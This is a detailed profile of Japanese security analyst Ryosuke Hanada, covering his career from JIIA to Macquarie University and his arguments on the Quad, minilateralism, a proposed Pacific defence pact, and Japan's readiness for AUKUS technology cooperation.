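# Ryosuke Hanada: career and views on Japan's security, from the Japan Institute of International Affairs to Macquarie University

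## Education and career from Tokyo to Sydney

Ryosuke Hanada is a Japanese analyst of foreign and security policy. From 2016 to 2020 he was a research fellow at the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), a foreign policy think tank in Tokyo. He is now a doctoral student and casual teacher at Macquarie University in Sydney. He writes about Japan's alliance with the United States, its partnership with Australia, and security cooperation among small groups of states in the Indo-Pacific.

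The latest dated evidence of Hanada's position, from May 2026, describes him as a PhD candidate. Macquarie's news site introduced him that way on 4 May when it reprinted *Australia and Japan face a similar dilemma* (Hanada and Lockyer, 2026), which he wrote with Adam Lockyer, an associate professor at the university. *Anxious Australia and jittery Japan deepen ‘quasi-alliance’ for an uneasy age* (Macquarie University, 2026), which records a comment to the press two days later, uses the same description. His biographies list no newer post and no completed doctorate.

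### From Waseda to JIIA

Hanada earned a bachelor's degree in law at Waseda University in Tokyo, then a Master of Arts in International Relations at the University of Warwick in Britain (2011–2012). His Macquarie University staff profile gives no dates for the law degree. His next listed position is at the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) in 2016, and none of his biographies covers the four years in between.

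JIIA works closely with the Japanese government. It bids for government research projects, brings in outside academics to staff them, and sends the results to the Foreign Ministry, the Cabinet Secretariat and the Cabinet Office before publishing them. It also edits a journal of international affairs that dates from 1960, holds regular talks with foreign think tanks, and runs the secretariat for Japan's part in monitoring nuclear tests. The fullest record of Hanada's work there is JIIA's *平成31年度 事業報告及び附属明細書* (2020), an annual report for April 2019 to March 2020. It lists him as 花田龍亮, with a post and duties that match those in his English biographies.

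That year Hanada belonged to a study group on maritime security and the rule of law, led by Tsutomu Kikuchi, a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University. He also helped to coordinate the project. The group started from a July 2016 ruling in which an arbitral tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea. The group sorted the region's governments by their response. Japan, the United States and Australia backed the ruling and publicly urged the parties to comply. Singapore and some of its neighbours supported it more quietly. Much of the rest of South-East Asia, along with South Korea, made no official statement of support, and only China called the ruling void. The group wanted to find out why governments that stood to gain from legal protection were so reluctant to speak up for it, and what Japan could do to persuade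 them.

Hanada put that question to people in the region on his research trips. In Malaysia, in June 2019, local experts told him that Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad had attacked Chinese investment as a new colonialism to discredit the previous government and reopen its contracts, not to drive the investment out. That December, when China and the South-East Asian states were negotiating a code of conduct for the South China Sea, Vietnamese researchers in Hanoi doubted that it would be finished within three years, be binding or change China's behaviour. They also had questions for Japan, including whether it would send ships on freedom of navigation operations, in which a navy sails through waters to contest another state's claim to control them.

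He also spoke at conferences. In Dhaka in November 2019, he defended the 2016 ruling, citing earlier cases between India and Bangladesh, and argued that the region could not have both a stable security environment and a working international order unless states obeyed such judgments. Later that month, at a workshop in Chuncheon, South Korea, he suggested that Tokyo and Seoul, whose relations were poor, look for common projects outside North-East Asia, in third countries where both were already active. These accounts come from his employer's summaries, which give his line of argument but little of his reasoning. They indicate that he supported a law-based maritime order early on and saw Japan as one of its promoters.

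### The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific

His other main duty at JIIA concerned the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a private international body through which think tanks discuss regional security and prepare advice for governments. JIIA has served as the secretariat of the Japanese committee since the council began. Most of the council's work happens in study groups, which run for two years and must produce something policymakers could use. Their memoranda go to bodies such as the ASEAN Regional Forum, the official security meeting built around the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The council's steering committee meets twice a year, and it holds a general conference every two years.

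Biographies differ on how large Hanada's part was. An author page from his JIIA years, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *Author* page beside an article of June 2018, has him "in charge of" CSCAP, which a reader could take to mean the whole organisation. The note printed with Hanada's *The rescheduling of Tokyo 2020 and Japan’s Foreign Policy* is narrower: he worked on the secretariat of CSCAP Japan. The narrower version fits the annual report better. There Hanada attends two steering committee meetings in 2019, in Kuala Lumpur and Hanoi, each time with the more senior Kikuchi, and joins study groups on peace in North-East Asia and on international law in cyberspace. (One of those entries may be wrong. The report has him at the cyberspace meeting in Kuala Lumpur on 11 and 12 November and also on his trip to Dhaka from 10 to 15 November.)

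The 2018 author page also lists Hanada as a PhD candidate at the Crawford School of Public Policy, part of the Australian National University in Canberra, while he was working for JIIA. Macquarie's list of his education and his later author notes do not mention this. Macquarie's list also omits his current doctorate and appears to cover only finished degrees, so it does not contradict the older page. He most likely enrolled at the Crawford School but did not complete the degree. The public record does not show when he began, when he stopped or why.

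### Perth and Macquarie

Hanada left JIIA in March 2020 and was Indo-Pacific Fellow at the Perth USAsia Centre, a think tank in Western Australia, from April to September. The pandemic had just forced the first postponement in Olympic history, and he wrote about what the delay of Tokyo 2020 meant for Japanese diplomacy. Hanada thought the delay had set back Japan's public diplomacy and disrupted its political calendar, but also gave the government a chance to show its commitment to international cooperation.

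Hanada became a research student at Macquarie in 2021, according to the biography on the *Ryosuke Hanada* page of the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank that has published six of his articles. He completed a Master of Research in Security Studies in 2022, with a thesis on Japanese policy under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, and went on to a doctorate. No biography gives the doctorate's start date, but he was enrolled by April 2024, when the note to Hanada (2024), *Japan’s post-WWII regime*, a policy brief about AUKUS, described him as a PhD student and sessional teacher in the Department of Security Studies and Criminology. Two years later, the note to Hanada (2026), *A Formal Defense Pact in the Indo-Pacific Is the Wrong Answer*, listed him as teaching in the School of International Studies.

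Macquarie calls Hanada both a "student" and a "candidate", so those labels do not conflict. ScholarLink, a website that compiles profiles of academics for applicants, titles its entry *Dr. Ryosuke Hanada* but describes Hanada in the text as a PhD student. The university's own pages should take precedence, and they indicate that Hanada does not yet hold a doctorate.

At Macquarie, Hanada has taught tutorials in the course Strategy and Security in the Indo-Pacific. From 7 to 30 September 2023 he led a research project, "Japan for Strategy: Bringing Japan into Australia's Defence and Intelligence Strategy". The university lists him as primary chief investigator and C. J. Fung as supervisor, along with four other participants. He has returned to the project's subject, how Australia might include Japan in its defence planning, in much of what he has published since.

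### Fellowships, publications and research interests

Alongside these posts, Hanada has taken part in shorter programmes for younger specialists. Macquarie lists five: the Perth fellowship, the Japan-US Partnership Program of the Research Institute for Peace and Security in Japan, the Young Strategist Forum of the German Marshall Fund, the Strategic Japan Program of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, and a young leaders' forum at the Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual defence summit in Singapore. According to JIIA's annual report, he attended the Shangri-La forum in 2019, when participants met Singapore's foreign minister and the head of US Indo-Pacific Command in small groups. Hanada's 2026 author note also lists the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank not on Macquarie's list. Most of these programmes bring people together for days or weeks, so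 they are better evidence of his contacts than of separate jobs.

His publications are mostly commentary. He writes regularly for the Lowy Institute's *Interpreter*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Strategist*, *East Asia Forum* and *The Diplomat*, and in 2026 he also wrote for *War on the Rocks* and *The Conversation*. Of the five 2026 publications on his Macquarie profile, four are commentary and the fifth, in *The Pacific Review*, is a 26-page peer-reviewed study of small-group cooperation. Journalists also quote him, as in Macquarie University's *As Japan seeks 'normal country' status, its US Patriot missile deal*, which describes him as a Sydney-based security analyst.

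The profile lists Japan's foreign and security policy, Indo-Pacific security, and international relations theory as his research interests. The Lowy Institute adds the Pacific Islands. Neither list includes economic security, technology policy or artificial intelligence, but he addresses them indirectly when he asks whether Japan could join a military technology partnership or how its defence industry should buy its parts.

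His years at JIIA do not change this. The institute set up a study group on emerging technologies and security in 2019, with hearings on AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology, but Hanada was not a member. He left in 2020, before the institute began a larger programme on economic security. That programme runs from 2023 to 2025, according to the institute's *外交・安全保障調査研究事業費補助金 補助事業実績報告書（最終版）*, a report to the government on a subsidised project.

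### The Quad, AUKUS and economic security

The Quad is a security dialogue among the United States, Japan, Australia and India. Its members use it for consultation and joint projects, but it does not commit them to defend one another. The United States has defence treaties with Japan and Australia but not with India.

AUKUS is the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in 2021. Its first part, Pillar One, is the plan to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Under Pillar Two, the three countries plan to develop and share other advanced military technologies, including AI, quantum technology and undersea systems. Japan is not a member. Since 2024, Hanada has contributed to the debate about bringing it in, which is almost entirely about Pillar Two.

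Economic security means protecting a country's supply chains, infrastructure and key technologies from coercion, disruption and theft. Japan's 2022 law on economic security covers four areas of policy, according to a commentary from the University of Tokyo. The state supports the supply of critical goods, such as semiconductors, batteries, antibiotics and fertiliser materials. It protects the safety and reliability of essential infrastructure such as communications networks. It guides joint research by companies and universities in advanced fields, including AI and robotics. It can also keep patents on sensitive technology secret.

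The usual example of the danger is China's restriction of rare earth exports in 2010, during a dispute over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. China then produced 97 per cent of the world's supply of these minerals, which manufacturers need for electronics, electric vehicles and weapons. The economist Shiro Armstrong points out in *Economic Security in Japan* (2024) that China had begun to limit its exports before the 2010 incident, so its motive is less certain than the standard account suggests. Japan cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from over 95 per cent to about half within two years, but low prices then drew buyers back and the share rose above 70 per cent again. Armstrong compares the new policies to insurance, with Japan's lost openness and productivity as the premium.

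## Small-group cooperation and the case against a Pacific defence treaty

Hanada was writing about small groups of states by June 2018, when the Quad had only just resumed. Officials from the four countries had met in Manila the previous November and in Singapore on 7 June. In an article for the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, Hanada defended the Quad against sceptics who thought that it would look hostile to China and that its members differed too much over China to act together. He saw two functions for it.

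Hanada saw balancing China as one role for the Quad. Japan had long combined engagement with China and hedging against it, and he took hedging to mean preparing for a China that did not behave responsibly. The aim was to negotiate with Beijing from a stronger position and keep it from overestimating its power. The Quad would help by reinforcing the American-led alliance system. It would also give the four governments a forum to consult on upholding international law, free trade and open sea lanes. He thought the region needed such a forum because President Trump cared little for these rules and because ASEAN works by consensus, which had let China stall any settlement in the South China Sea.

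Hanada gave two answers to the worry about provoking China. First, relations between Tokyo and Beijing had improved while the Quad was restarting, and Premier Li Keqiang had visited Tokyo in May 2018. Second, Australia had backed away from the Quad in 2008, partly to avoid offending Beijing, and China had pressed its maritime claims anyway. Neither case proves much. By mid-2018 the Quad had held two meetings of officials, which gave Beijing little to retaliate against.

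Hanada called the Quad largely symbolic. Its four navies had exercised together only once, in 2007, and most practical cooperation took place in groups of three. He wanted to build it up in stages, from officials' talks to informal meetings of leaders and then a yearly summit. His model was the trilateral arrangement among China, Japan and South Korea. It also excludes other countries, but he thought its results had justified it. Governments later followed much of this path. Australia rejoined the Malabar naval exercise in 2020, and the four leaders held their first summit in 2021.

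He returned to the subject in 2019 with a paper on the Quad's role in the "Free and Open Indo-Pacific", the Abe government's name for its regional strategy. CSIS's *Strategic Japan* programme, which brings Japanese scholars to Washington for short visits with a grant from the Japanese government, lists the paper among four on carrying out that strategy.

### What makes a group minilateral

Minilateralism is cooperation among a deliberately small group of states for a particular purpose. Scholars define its limits differently. Tarapore and Taylor, in *Minilaterals and Deterrence*, describe such groups as small, issue-based, informal and uninstitutionalised. Koga, in *A New Strategic Minilateralism in the Indo-Pacific*, writes that more institutionalised and strategically oriented forms began to emerge in the late 2010s. He attributes the recent wave to China's rise and the lack of regional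 institutions able to respond to it, and identifies China's rejection of the 2016 South China Sea ruling as a catalyst.

Hanada's one peer-reviewed article of 2026 tackles this problem of definition. In *Minilateralism* (2025), which appeared online that September before its print publication in *The Pacific Review*, he argues that earlier definitions leave the concept's boundaries unclear. His method is to compare minilateralism with four neighbouring forms of cooperation. In ordinary usage they differ as follows:

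| Form | Who takes part |
|---|---|
| Bilateralism | Two states |
| Multilateralism | Many states under general rules, often with near-universal membership |
| Plurilateralism | The states willing to sign a given agreement, usually with a way in for others |
| Regionalism | States that share a geographical area |

Hanada defines minilateralism by purpose and exclusion rather than by the number of members, which distinguishes it only from bilateralism. He calls it a purposive kind of "exclusive cooperation". His complaint about ASEAN shows why he includes exclusion in the definition. If any state in the area can join, a group must accommodate members who disagree with its aim, and one of them can block it. Choosing its members allows a group to settle the aim first.

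The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact around the Pacific, is plurilateral. Its eleven original members were few enough to make it look minilateral, but other economies can apply, and Britain has joined. Katada (2025) also classes it as plurilateral in *The Rise of Plurilateral Trade Agreements and the Future of Trade*. AUKUS is plainly minilateral, since its three members chose one another for specific military projects. The Quad also has a fixed membership, but its agenda is so broad that its purpose is harder to state. The China–Japan–South Korea trilateral is harder to classify. Hanada treated it in 2018 as a minilateral model, but its members are three neighbours in North-East Asia, and it could as easily be called small-scale regionalism.

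A defence pact of four states would count as minilateral if a group only has to be small, purposive and exclusive, but not on Tarapore and Taylor's definition, because a binding treaty is formal and institutionalised. Every group Hanada favours leaves countries out, so he cannot object to such a pact merely because it does too, and his case has to rest on what a binding promise adds.

### Ratner's proposal

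Ely Ratner was the Pentagon's assistant secretary for the Indo-Pacific under President Biden and is now a principal at the Marathon Initiative, an American policy institute. In *The Case for a Pacific Defense Pact*, Ratner (2025) argued that the threat from China had made a collective defence treaty in Asia viable and essential, after decades in which it had been neither possible nor necessary. The United States already has separate treaties with Japan, Australia and the Philippines, and the pact would bind all four countries to one another.

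Delamotte's *Why there is no Asian NATO or Pacific Alliance?* quotes passages in which Ratner chose these four as the countries most aligned and most ready to confront China together, and left room for others to join later. Obligations would be reciprocal, so the United States would receive a promise of help as well as give one. Delamotte thinks Asian states do not want such an alliance, although Shigeru Ishiba, then Japan's prime minister, had floated an "Asian NATO" in 2024.

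The case for the treaty is about preparation as much as law. Allies who expect to fight together can plan together, place forces where they are needed and agree in advance who commands. China would then be less tempted to attack, because it would face a joint response that it could not easily split. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay (2025), Ratner wrote that if the Trump administration lacked the ambition for a pact, defence establishments should still lay the foundations for later leaders. This is close to what Hanada would recommend.

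That autumn, *Foreign Affairs* published *Should Asia Make It Official?* (Jimbo and Ratner, 2025), an exchange about the essay. Ken Jimbo, a professor at Keio University who has advised Japan's National Security Secretariat, objected that a flexible network of two- and three-country agreements was already working. Ratner replied that these mechanisms were important, even unprecedented, but "too informal to deliver true and lasting combat-credible deterrence". He argued that without a formal pact, leaders would lack prepared options for collective defence in a crisis.

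### Diverging threats and doubtful promises

Hanada replied in *War on the Rocks* in April 2026. He agrees with Ratner that American alliances in the region lack a shared command structure and could not respond collectively to a major attack, but he disputes Ratner's solution.

Hanada begins by writing that the four governments see the Chinese threat very differently, though he does not discuss each one. Jimbo had earlier noted that Japan's strategy favours defence cooperation with its neighbours but not mutual defence commitments, that Australia is far from the likely battlefields, and that the Philippines cannot yet conduct serious joint operations. Distance and weak forces are separate problems from how governments see China, and joint training could strengthen Philippine forces with or without a treaty. At a lecture Ratner gave in Sydney, Hanada thought the moderators and audience used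 Trump's failings to avoid discussing military integration at all, and he concluded that Australia had not grasped how serious the situation was.

These differences create what Hanada calls a "commitment hazard", a phrase Jimbo had already used. Allies may be bound by promises they will not keep, and Jimbo expected China to test them. If Chinese ships blockaded a Philippine outpost and Australia decided that the incident did not justify war, a treaty would turn Australia's absence from a disappointment into a broken promise, and Beijing would have reason to doubt the other promises. Both men also fear that the pact would put off countries unwilling to join, and Jimbo names India and South Korea.

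Ratner's answer to Jimbo only partly addresses this hazard. Joint planning makes it easier for a government to keep its word, but it cannot make that government willing to do so. However, Washington's existing treaties carry the same hazard, and they have lasted for more than seventy years.

### Would a treaty hasten the war?

*Would an Asian NATO Be Good for America?* (Chivvis and Ratner, 2025) discusses the common criticism that an Asian alliance would raise tensions with China. Hanada worries more specifically about timing. Ratner wants Xi Jinping to conclude each day that today is not the day to attack, but Hanada points out that this calculation depends on what Xi expects of tomorrow. A treaty takes months or years to draft, negotiate and ratify, and Chinese planners who believed it would permanently remove their military options might act before it took effect.

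Hanada uses Pearl Harbor as his precedent. Following the political scientist Dale Copeland, he argues that Japan attacked in December 1941 because its leaders thought time was against them, as American industry was mobilising and the oil embargo was wearing down their forces. In June, the Japanese army and navy had agreed on a policy outline that allowed for war if an embargo threatened the country's existence, or if encirclement became "no longer tolerable for national defense". Hanada combines this argument with the peak power theory of Michael Beckley and Hal Brands, which holds that rising powers are most dangerous when they see their advantage starting to slip.

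Hanada gives no figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose Beijing values a successful attack at +100 and a failed one at −100. Attacking now at 50 per cent odds is worth 0. If China expects its odds to reach 70 per cent later, waiting is worth 40 (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100), so it waits. If negotiations then begin on a treaty that would remove the later option, Beijing has to choose between attacking at once and living with the status quo. Attacking, still worth 0, is the better choice if Beijing values the status quo at −5, but not if it values it at +10, even though the window is closing.

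The argument therefore also requires that China's leaders would find peace on existing terms worse than an even gamble on war, which Hanada does not establish. Japan was running out of oil in 1941, but a defence pact would not by itself deprive China of fuel or trade, so the encirclement clause of the June outline is a closer parallel than the embargo. Hanada also conflates peak power theory with prospect theory, a psychological theory that people take greater risks to avoid losses. If prospect theory applies to Xi, he might attack at worse odds than these calculations suggest, but only if he already regards the status quo as a loss.

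Hanada describes one way to negotiate a treaty safely. Washington could draft the text in private and send it to its allies and Beijing at the same time, and the president would assure them that nobody would sign as long as China refrained from force. This would give China a reason to hold back. He thinks the plan is unworkable at present, because allies already unsure of Washington would suspect it of making a private deal with Beijing.

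### Would China also fear informal integration?

Hanada's alternative could create the same problem as a treaty. He wants the allies to build command structures and habits of cooperation that would make their resistance "genuinely overwhelming". If they succeed, China loses the option of striking later, and a leadership that values the status quo at −5 has a reason to strike early.

Two differences favour his approach. A treaty negotiation begins publicly and has a ratification date, while exercises and liaison posts build up with no obvious deadline. Joint capability also reduces China's chances straight away, which an unratified treaty does not. In the illustration, cutting China's present odds from 50 to 47 per cent lowers the value of an immediate attack to −6, slightly below the status quo at −5. Ratner could answer that the allies can build capability while they negotiate. The timing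 argument would then support building capability before announcing a treaty, but would not settle whether a treaty should follow.

Chinese publications object even to informal steps. In June 2026 China Military Online's *Japan's deepening defense ties with Philippines undermine peace and stability in Asia-Pacific* condemned Japan's arms transfers to Manila, the two countries' joint exercises, their talks on sharing military information and the agreement that lets their troops visit each other's territory. Hanada cites that last agreement as an example of quiet progress. Beijing has therefore noticed these steps, and Hanada's claim that the allies have avoided setting off a "desperation dynamic" rests mainly on the fact that China has not attacked.

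Other Chinese commentary is dismissive. When Australia and the Philippines signed a defence arrangement in November 2026, Global Times' *Australia, Philippines sign defense pact amid South China Sea tensions* (2026) quoted a Chinese expert who doubted that the United States, Japan, Australia and the Philippines could act in unison. Articles in state media are poor evidence of what military planners believe. But if Beijing does consider the group divided, the group is unlikely to frighten it into war, as Hanada would expect, and also unlikely to deter it, which is Ratner's complaint. Neha Sehr Khan (2026), in *Mutual Hedging, Not Mutual Defense*, agrees with Ratner about deterrence, though Khan's argument does not depend on his treaty being feasible. Khan argues that a former Pentagon official's call for a binding pact exposes the weakness of the looser strategy, and that minilateralism offers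 a "hollow promise".

### Command before law

Hanada's last objection concerns effort. Diplomats and legislatures can handle only so much, and he asks which part of deterrence repays the work best: a legal foundation, combined command, or the ability to operate together. Hanada puts operational ability at the top, then command, then law. As evidence he lists what governments have already done:

- The United States, Japan and Australia agreed on information-sharing in 2016 and on refuelling and resupplying one another's ships in 2025.
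- Japan's agreements on visiting forces took effect with Australia in 2023 and with the Philippines in 2025.
- Australia has joined the Japanese-American command exercises Keen Edge and Yama Sakura since 2023.
- The three countries planned a fighter exercise in Australia for July 2026 and live-fire air and missile defence exercises for 2027.

This record shows that limited agreements with a clear military use have been easier to conclude than a general promise to fight. But the agreements governments found possible may not be the ones that deter China most. Several entries are also legal agreements, so law and capability are less separate than his ranking implies.

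On command, Hanada cites the American-British-Dutch-Australian Command, which the Allies set up in January 1942 to defend South-East Asia and which collapsed within weeks. He blames conflicting priorities and the lack of unified command, not the lack of a treaty. In March the Allies created the Southwest Pacific Area under General Douglas MacArthur, who took charge of all Australian combat units in the theatre, while Canberra nominally kept national authority over them. The United States and Australia had no defence treaty at the time. Hanada contrasts this with the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), a failed cold war alliance that had mutual defence obligations but no combined command.

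These cases show that a treaty is neither necessary for a working command nor enough to create one. They are weaker evidence about peacetime, because Australia put its troops under MacArthur when Japan was advancing towards it, and no comparable pressure exists today. NATO is the main example of a command that allies built before a war. Its members signed their treaty in 1949 and set up an integrated headquarters two years later. A new Pacific command could build on each ally's existing treaty with Washington.

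Hanada calls his goal a "(South)West Pacific Command 2.0", an allied operational headquarters that would grow out of exercises, planning and joint work to strengthen the Philippine forces. Japan took a step toward this in 2025, when it put its army, navy and air force under a single Joint Operations Command. The United States has decided to give its headquarters in Japan a larger command role. The two countries still have separate chains of command, which could slow them when they choose targets and strike together.

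Only the US Indo-Pacific Command has experience of running a war across a whole theatre, so Hanada expects allied forces to end up under it whatever a treaty says. He concludes that Japan, Australia and the Philippines should ask for integration now, because allies with officers inside American headquarters will have more influence in a crisis. Yet he also argues that Washington has good reason to put off deciding who commands whom, so his plan depends on three smaller allies persuading the United States to settle a question it would rather leave open. It also asks their leaders to place forces under American direction when, as he admits, Trump's war on Iran has revived their fear that Washington will drag them into its conflicts. A treaty at least spells out when an ally must fight, whereas having officers and units inside an American command could draw a country into a war gradually.

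The preference for combined commands over treaties predates this debate. In Nikkei Asia's *Create a NATO for the Pacific, U.S. senator proposes* (2022), the former Pentagon official Elbridge Colby opposed a formal multilateral alliance and recommended a combined US-Japanese command modelled on the one in South Korea. A commentary for the Lowy Institute describes smaller arrangements already in place, including a joint intelligence cell at Yokota Air Base in Japan and a US-Philippine coordination centre near Manila.

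Hanada concedes that none of the steps he lists yet amounts to the "deeper institutionalization" Ratner wants. Both men favour that goal, but they disagree about whether governments will reach it without a treaty. The latest test is the pact that Australia and the Philippines signed on 15 November 2026. It provides for closer cooperation between their land, sea and air forces, according to Reuters' *Philippines, Australia sign defence pact with eye on China* (2026). It also opens the way for rotations of Australian troops and Australian investment in Philippine military facilities, as Chavez (2026) reports in *New pact positions the Philippines as a defense hub for Australian troops*. Hanada's bottom-up approach predicts access and facilities of this kind, but the shared headquarters he wants would require the governments to go considerably further.

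## Whether Japan can join AUKUS technology projects

AUKUS members share technology more freely with one another than with outsiders, so a newcomer has to convince them that it can protect what they share. Hanada first assessed Japan's chances in *No, Japan is not ready for AUKUS*, a 2023 article for The Strategist. Taro Aso, a former prime minister, had just called for "JAUKUS", meaning AUKUS with Japan added. Hanada replied that Japan's lack of effective laws against espionage was a fundamental obstacle. In an April 2024 brief for the Perth USAsia Centre, Hanada also cited Japan's restrictive rules on arms exports and concluded that JAUKUS was not yet a realistic possibility.

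In March 2026, he wrote in The Strategist's *Under Takaichi, JAUKUS is increasingly plausible* (2026) that his new assessment was "almost the opposite" of the one from 2023. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had just won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, and she had promised to tackle most of the problems on his list.

All three texts are about Pillar Two. George Mulgan (2024), in *Can Japan contribute to AUKUS?*, counts eight areas of work, including AI, cyber, electronic warfare and hypersonic weapons. Hanada asks who may share secrets in these fields, but does not discuss whether the AI systems are safe.

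### What Japan could contribute

Hanada has consistently held that Japan would be useful to AUKUS. The 2024 brief bases its case on Japan's advanced manufacturing and defence capabilities. Macquarie University's *U.S., U.K. and Australia consider working with Japan on AUKUS security pact* (2024) quotes a fuller argument from a paper he wrote that year. He argued that Japan could supply workers and resources for making intermediate materials, which go into finished military or dual-use equipment. He expected Japan to act as a "force multiplier", above all in air and missile defence, autonomous systems and maritime security.

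George Mulgan gives examples of such work. In January 2024 a report revealed that Japan's defence ministry had reached an agreement with the Pentagon on AI-piloted aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters. The same month, Japan and Australia agreed to four years of joint research on using sound to send messages underwater between their uncrewed vehicles. George Mulgan suggests that Japan is therefore already in "a JAUKUS-type arrangement". But Japan is still catching up in some fields. It trails Russia and China in electronic warfare, and it set up a consortium of about 40 agencies, companies and universities because it was behind the United States, Britain and China in underwater drones.

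By 2026 Hanada had a more specific proposal, for joint missile production. Japan's upgraded Type-12 anti-ship missile has a range of at least 1,000 kilometres, twice that of the first version of the American Precision Strike Missile. He thought the Type-12 should compete on price, at about US$3 million a round. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney has likewise recommended that Japan, Australia and the United States combine their munitions programmes, starting with components such as rocket motors. That plan would not require Japan to join AUKUS.

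### Secrecy and espionage law

Japan's Specially Designated Secrets Act, in force since 2014, lets the government classify certain information about security and diplomacy and punish leaks with up to ten years in prison. Australia punishes espionage with up to life imprisonment, and the American Espionage Act allows the death penalty. Hanada also points to the 27 offences that Australia introduced in 2018, including preparing to spy, which carries 15 years, and foreign interference, which carries up to 20.

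The comparison makes Japan look more lenient than it is. The heaviest American penalties are for passing defence information to a foreign power. The usual American maximum for unauthorised disclosure that doesn't involve a foreign power is ten years, the same as in Japan. Japan's law falls short in not treating spying for another state as a much more serious crime than leaking.

Hanada's second complaint is that the act covers too few activities. It punishes disclosing secrets, obtaining them, and conspiring or inciting others to do either. One article covers obtaining secrets for a foreign country, though the act does not define the term. Hanada reads the act as not covering possessing, concealing, copying or communicating secrets. RUSI's *Re-Establishing Japan's Intelligence Capability* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, quotes an expert on two further gaps: the act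 protects only information that an agency has formally designated as secret, and it does not criminalise working covertly for a foreign power or taking its money. The first gap matters for Pillar Two because sensitive AI or quantum research may begin in companies and laboratories long before an official classifies it.

Trade secrets come under another law, the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, which also has a ten-year maximum. Prosecutors must show that the accused sought an unjust profit or meant to damage the owner of the secret. If an engineer gave a sonar design to a foreign intelligence officer out of political sympathy and took no money, a Japanese prosecutor might have to prove that the engineer wanted to hurt the company, whereas the central question under the Australian definition would be whether the information was meant for a foreign principal. Hanada's 2026 article describes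 the Japanese rule as a requirement to prove a profit motive, which overstates the problem because intent to cause damage is also enough.

Hanada traces these gaps to the war and the reaction against it. Japan's criminal code once punished spying for "the enemy" with anything from five years in prison to death. After 1945 the government deleted the article because the concept of an enemy did not fit a constitution that renounced war. When the Abe government introduced the secrets act, opponents recalled the 1925 law that the authorities had used to arrest and torture communists and other dissidents. Hanada treats this history mainly as an obstacle to overcome, but it also explains why Japanese voters might want narrow offences and firm limits on the state, whatever AUKUS members prefer.

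### Universities and laboratories

Research security means protecting universities and laboratories from espionage and foreign interference. In 2023 Hanada compared Japan with Australia, which uses several tools. The federal government can cancel agreements that state bodies make with foreign governments. People who act for foreign principals must register. A task force set up in 2019 advises universities on training staff to recognise interference, and the main academic funding body has a policy on these risks.

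Japanese universities, by contrast, relied on voluntary checks of foreign researchers. Hanada said the universities were reluctant to do these checks and had no intelligence capability of their own. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, strongly opposed intervention by the Japanese government but had taken no official position on interference by foreign governments.

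In 2026 he called this barrier the "least resolved". Parliament can lengthen a prison sentence by passing a law, but universities have to decide which projects are sensitive, who should check a visiting researcher's ties and what to do when the answer is unclear, without closing themselves to foreign colleagues. Hanada expects AUKUS members to look at how Japan carries out its reforms as well as at the laws it passes.

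### Arms exports and the Mogami frigate

A country gains little from joint technology projects if it cannot export the finished equipment to its partners. Until April 2026, Japan allowed exports of finished defence products in only five non-lethal categories: rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping. It made an exception for equipment it developed jointly with another country.

In August 2025 Australia chose an upgraded version of Japan's Mogami-class frigate, and the exception covered the project because Japan's defence ministry classified it as joint development. Hanada cites a finding by the United States Studies Centre that Australia's changes were largely limited to translating the combat management system and complying with regulations. He concludes that Japan could already get round its export rules when it wanted to. That conclusion weakens the argument of his 2024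 brief, in which he counted those rules among the main reasons JAUKUS was unrealistic.

The cabinet has since removed the five-category limit. According to The Strategist's *Good news*, Japan can now export any type of finished equipment to the 17 countries that have the necessary agreements with it, including all three AUKUS members. Recipients must keep the technology secure and use it in line with the UN Charter. Countries at war remain excluded unless Japan's National Security Council makes an exception. That same month, the Japanese and Australian defence ministers met in Melbourne to finalise contracts for 11 frigates.

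The frigate is good evidence that Japan can build a complex system for a partner and is willing to share its technology. It is weaker evidence about Pillar Two, because Japan is mostly the supplier in the frigate project and so bears much of the risk of a leak, whereas in AUKUS projects the three members would be trusting Japan with their secrets.

### What Takaichi's government has delivered

The table sets Hanada's barriers beside the reforms he cited in March 2026 and the position in late 2026.

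| Barrier | Hanada in 2023–2024 | Change he cited in March 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Ten-year maximum, against life or more in Australia and the United States | A planned anti-espionage law with heavier sentences | No bill yet; the government aims for spring 2027 at the earliest |
| Offences covered | Several forms of spying omitted; trade secrets law requires intent to profit or do damage | The same planned law, with wider coverage | No bill yet; plans include a register of foreign agents |
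| Divided intelligence services | Not on his list | A planned central agency, and a national strategy due in 2026 | Bureau in operation since the summer; strategy due by spring 2027 |
| Research security | Voluntary checks and little guidance | None; "least resolved" | The outline of the register does not mention universities |
| Arms exports | Restrictive rules | The Mogami deal and a ruling-party proposal to loosen the rules | Five-category limit removed in April 2026 |

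The intelligence reform came roughly when Hanada expected it. Japan had spread its intelligence work across at least six agencies, and he wanted one accountable body for foreign partners to deal with. In May 2026, parliament passed a law creating a council of the prime minister and nine other ministers, with a National Intelligence Bureau to serve it. Japan Today's *Japan to launch new intelligence bureau on July 31* (2026) reports that the bureau was upgraded from an existing cabinet office and that the cabinet kept that office's head, Kazuya Hara, as director.

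*The Implications of Japan’s New National Intelligence Bureau* (Martin, 2026) describes the bureau as an important early step that opens the way to closer cooperation with the United States and other partners. Lowy Institute's *How 40 years of failed intelligence reform finally succeeded* calls the reform modest in appearance and credits the government with designing a law that the public would accept. In December, *Japan’s Golden Opportunity to Revamp Its National Security* (Peritz, 2026) warned that the bureau had limited time to define its role before inertia set in. Hanada expected the intelligence strategy in 2026, but *A National Intelligence Strategy for Japan* (Takahata, 2026) says it is now due by spring 2027.

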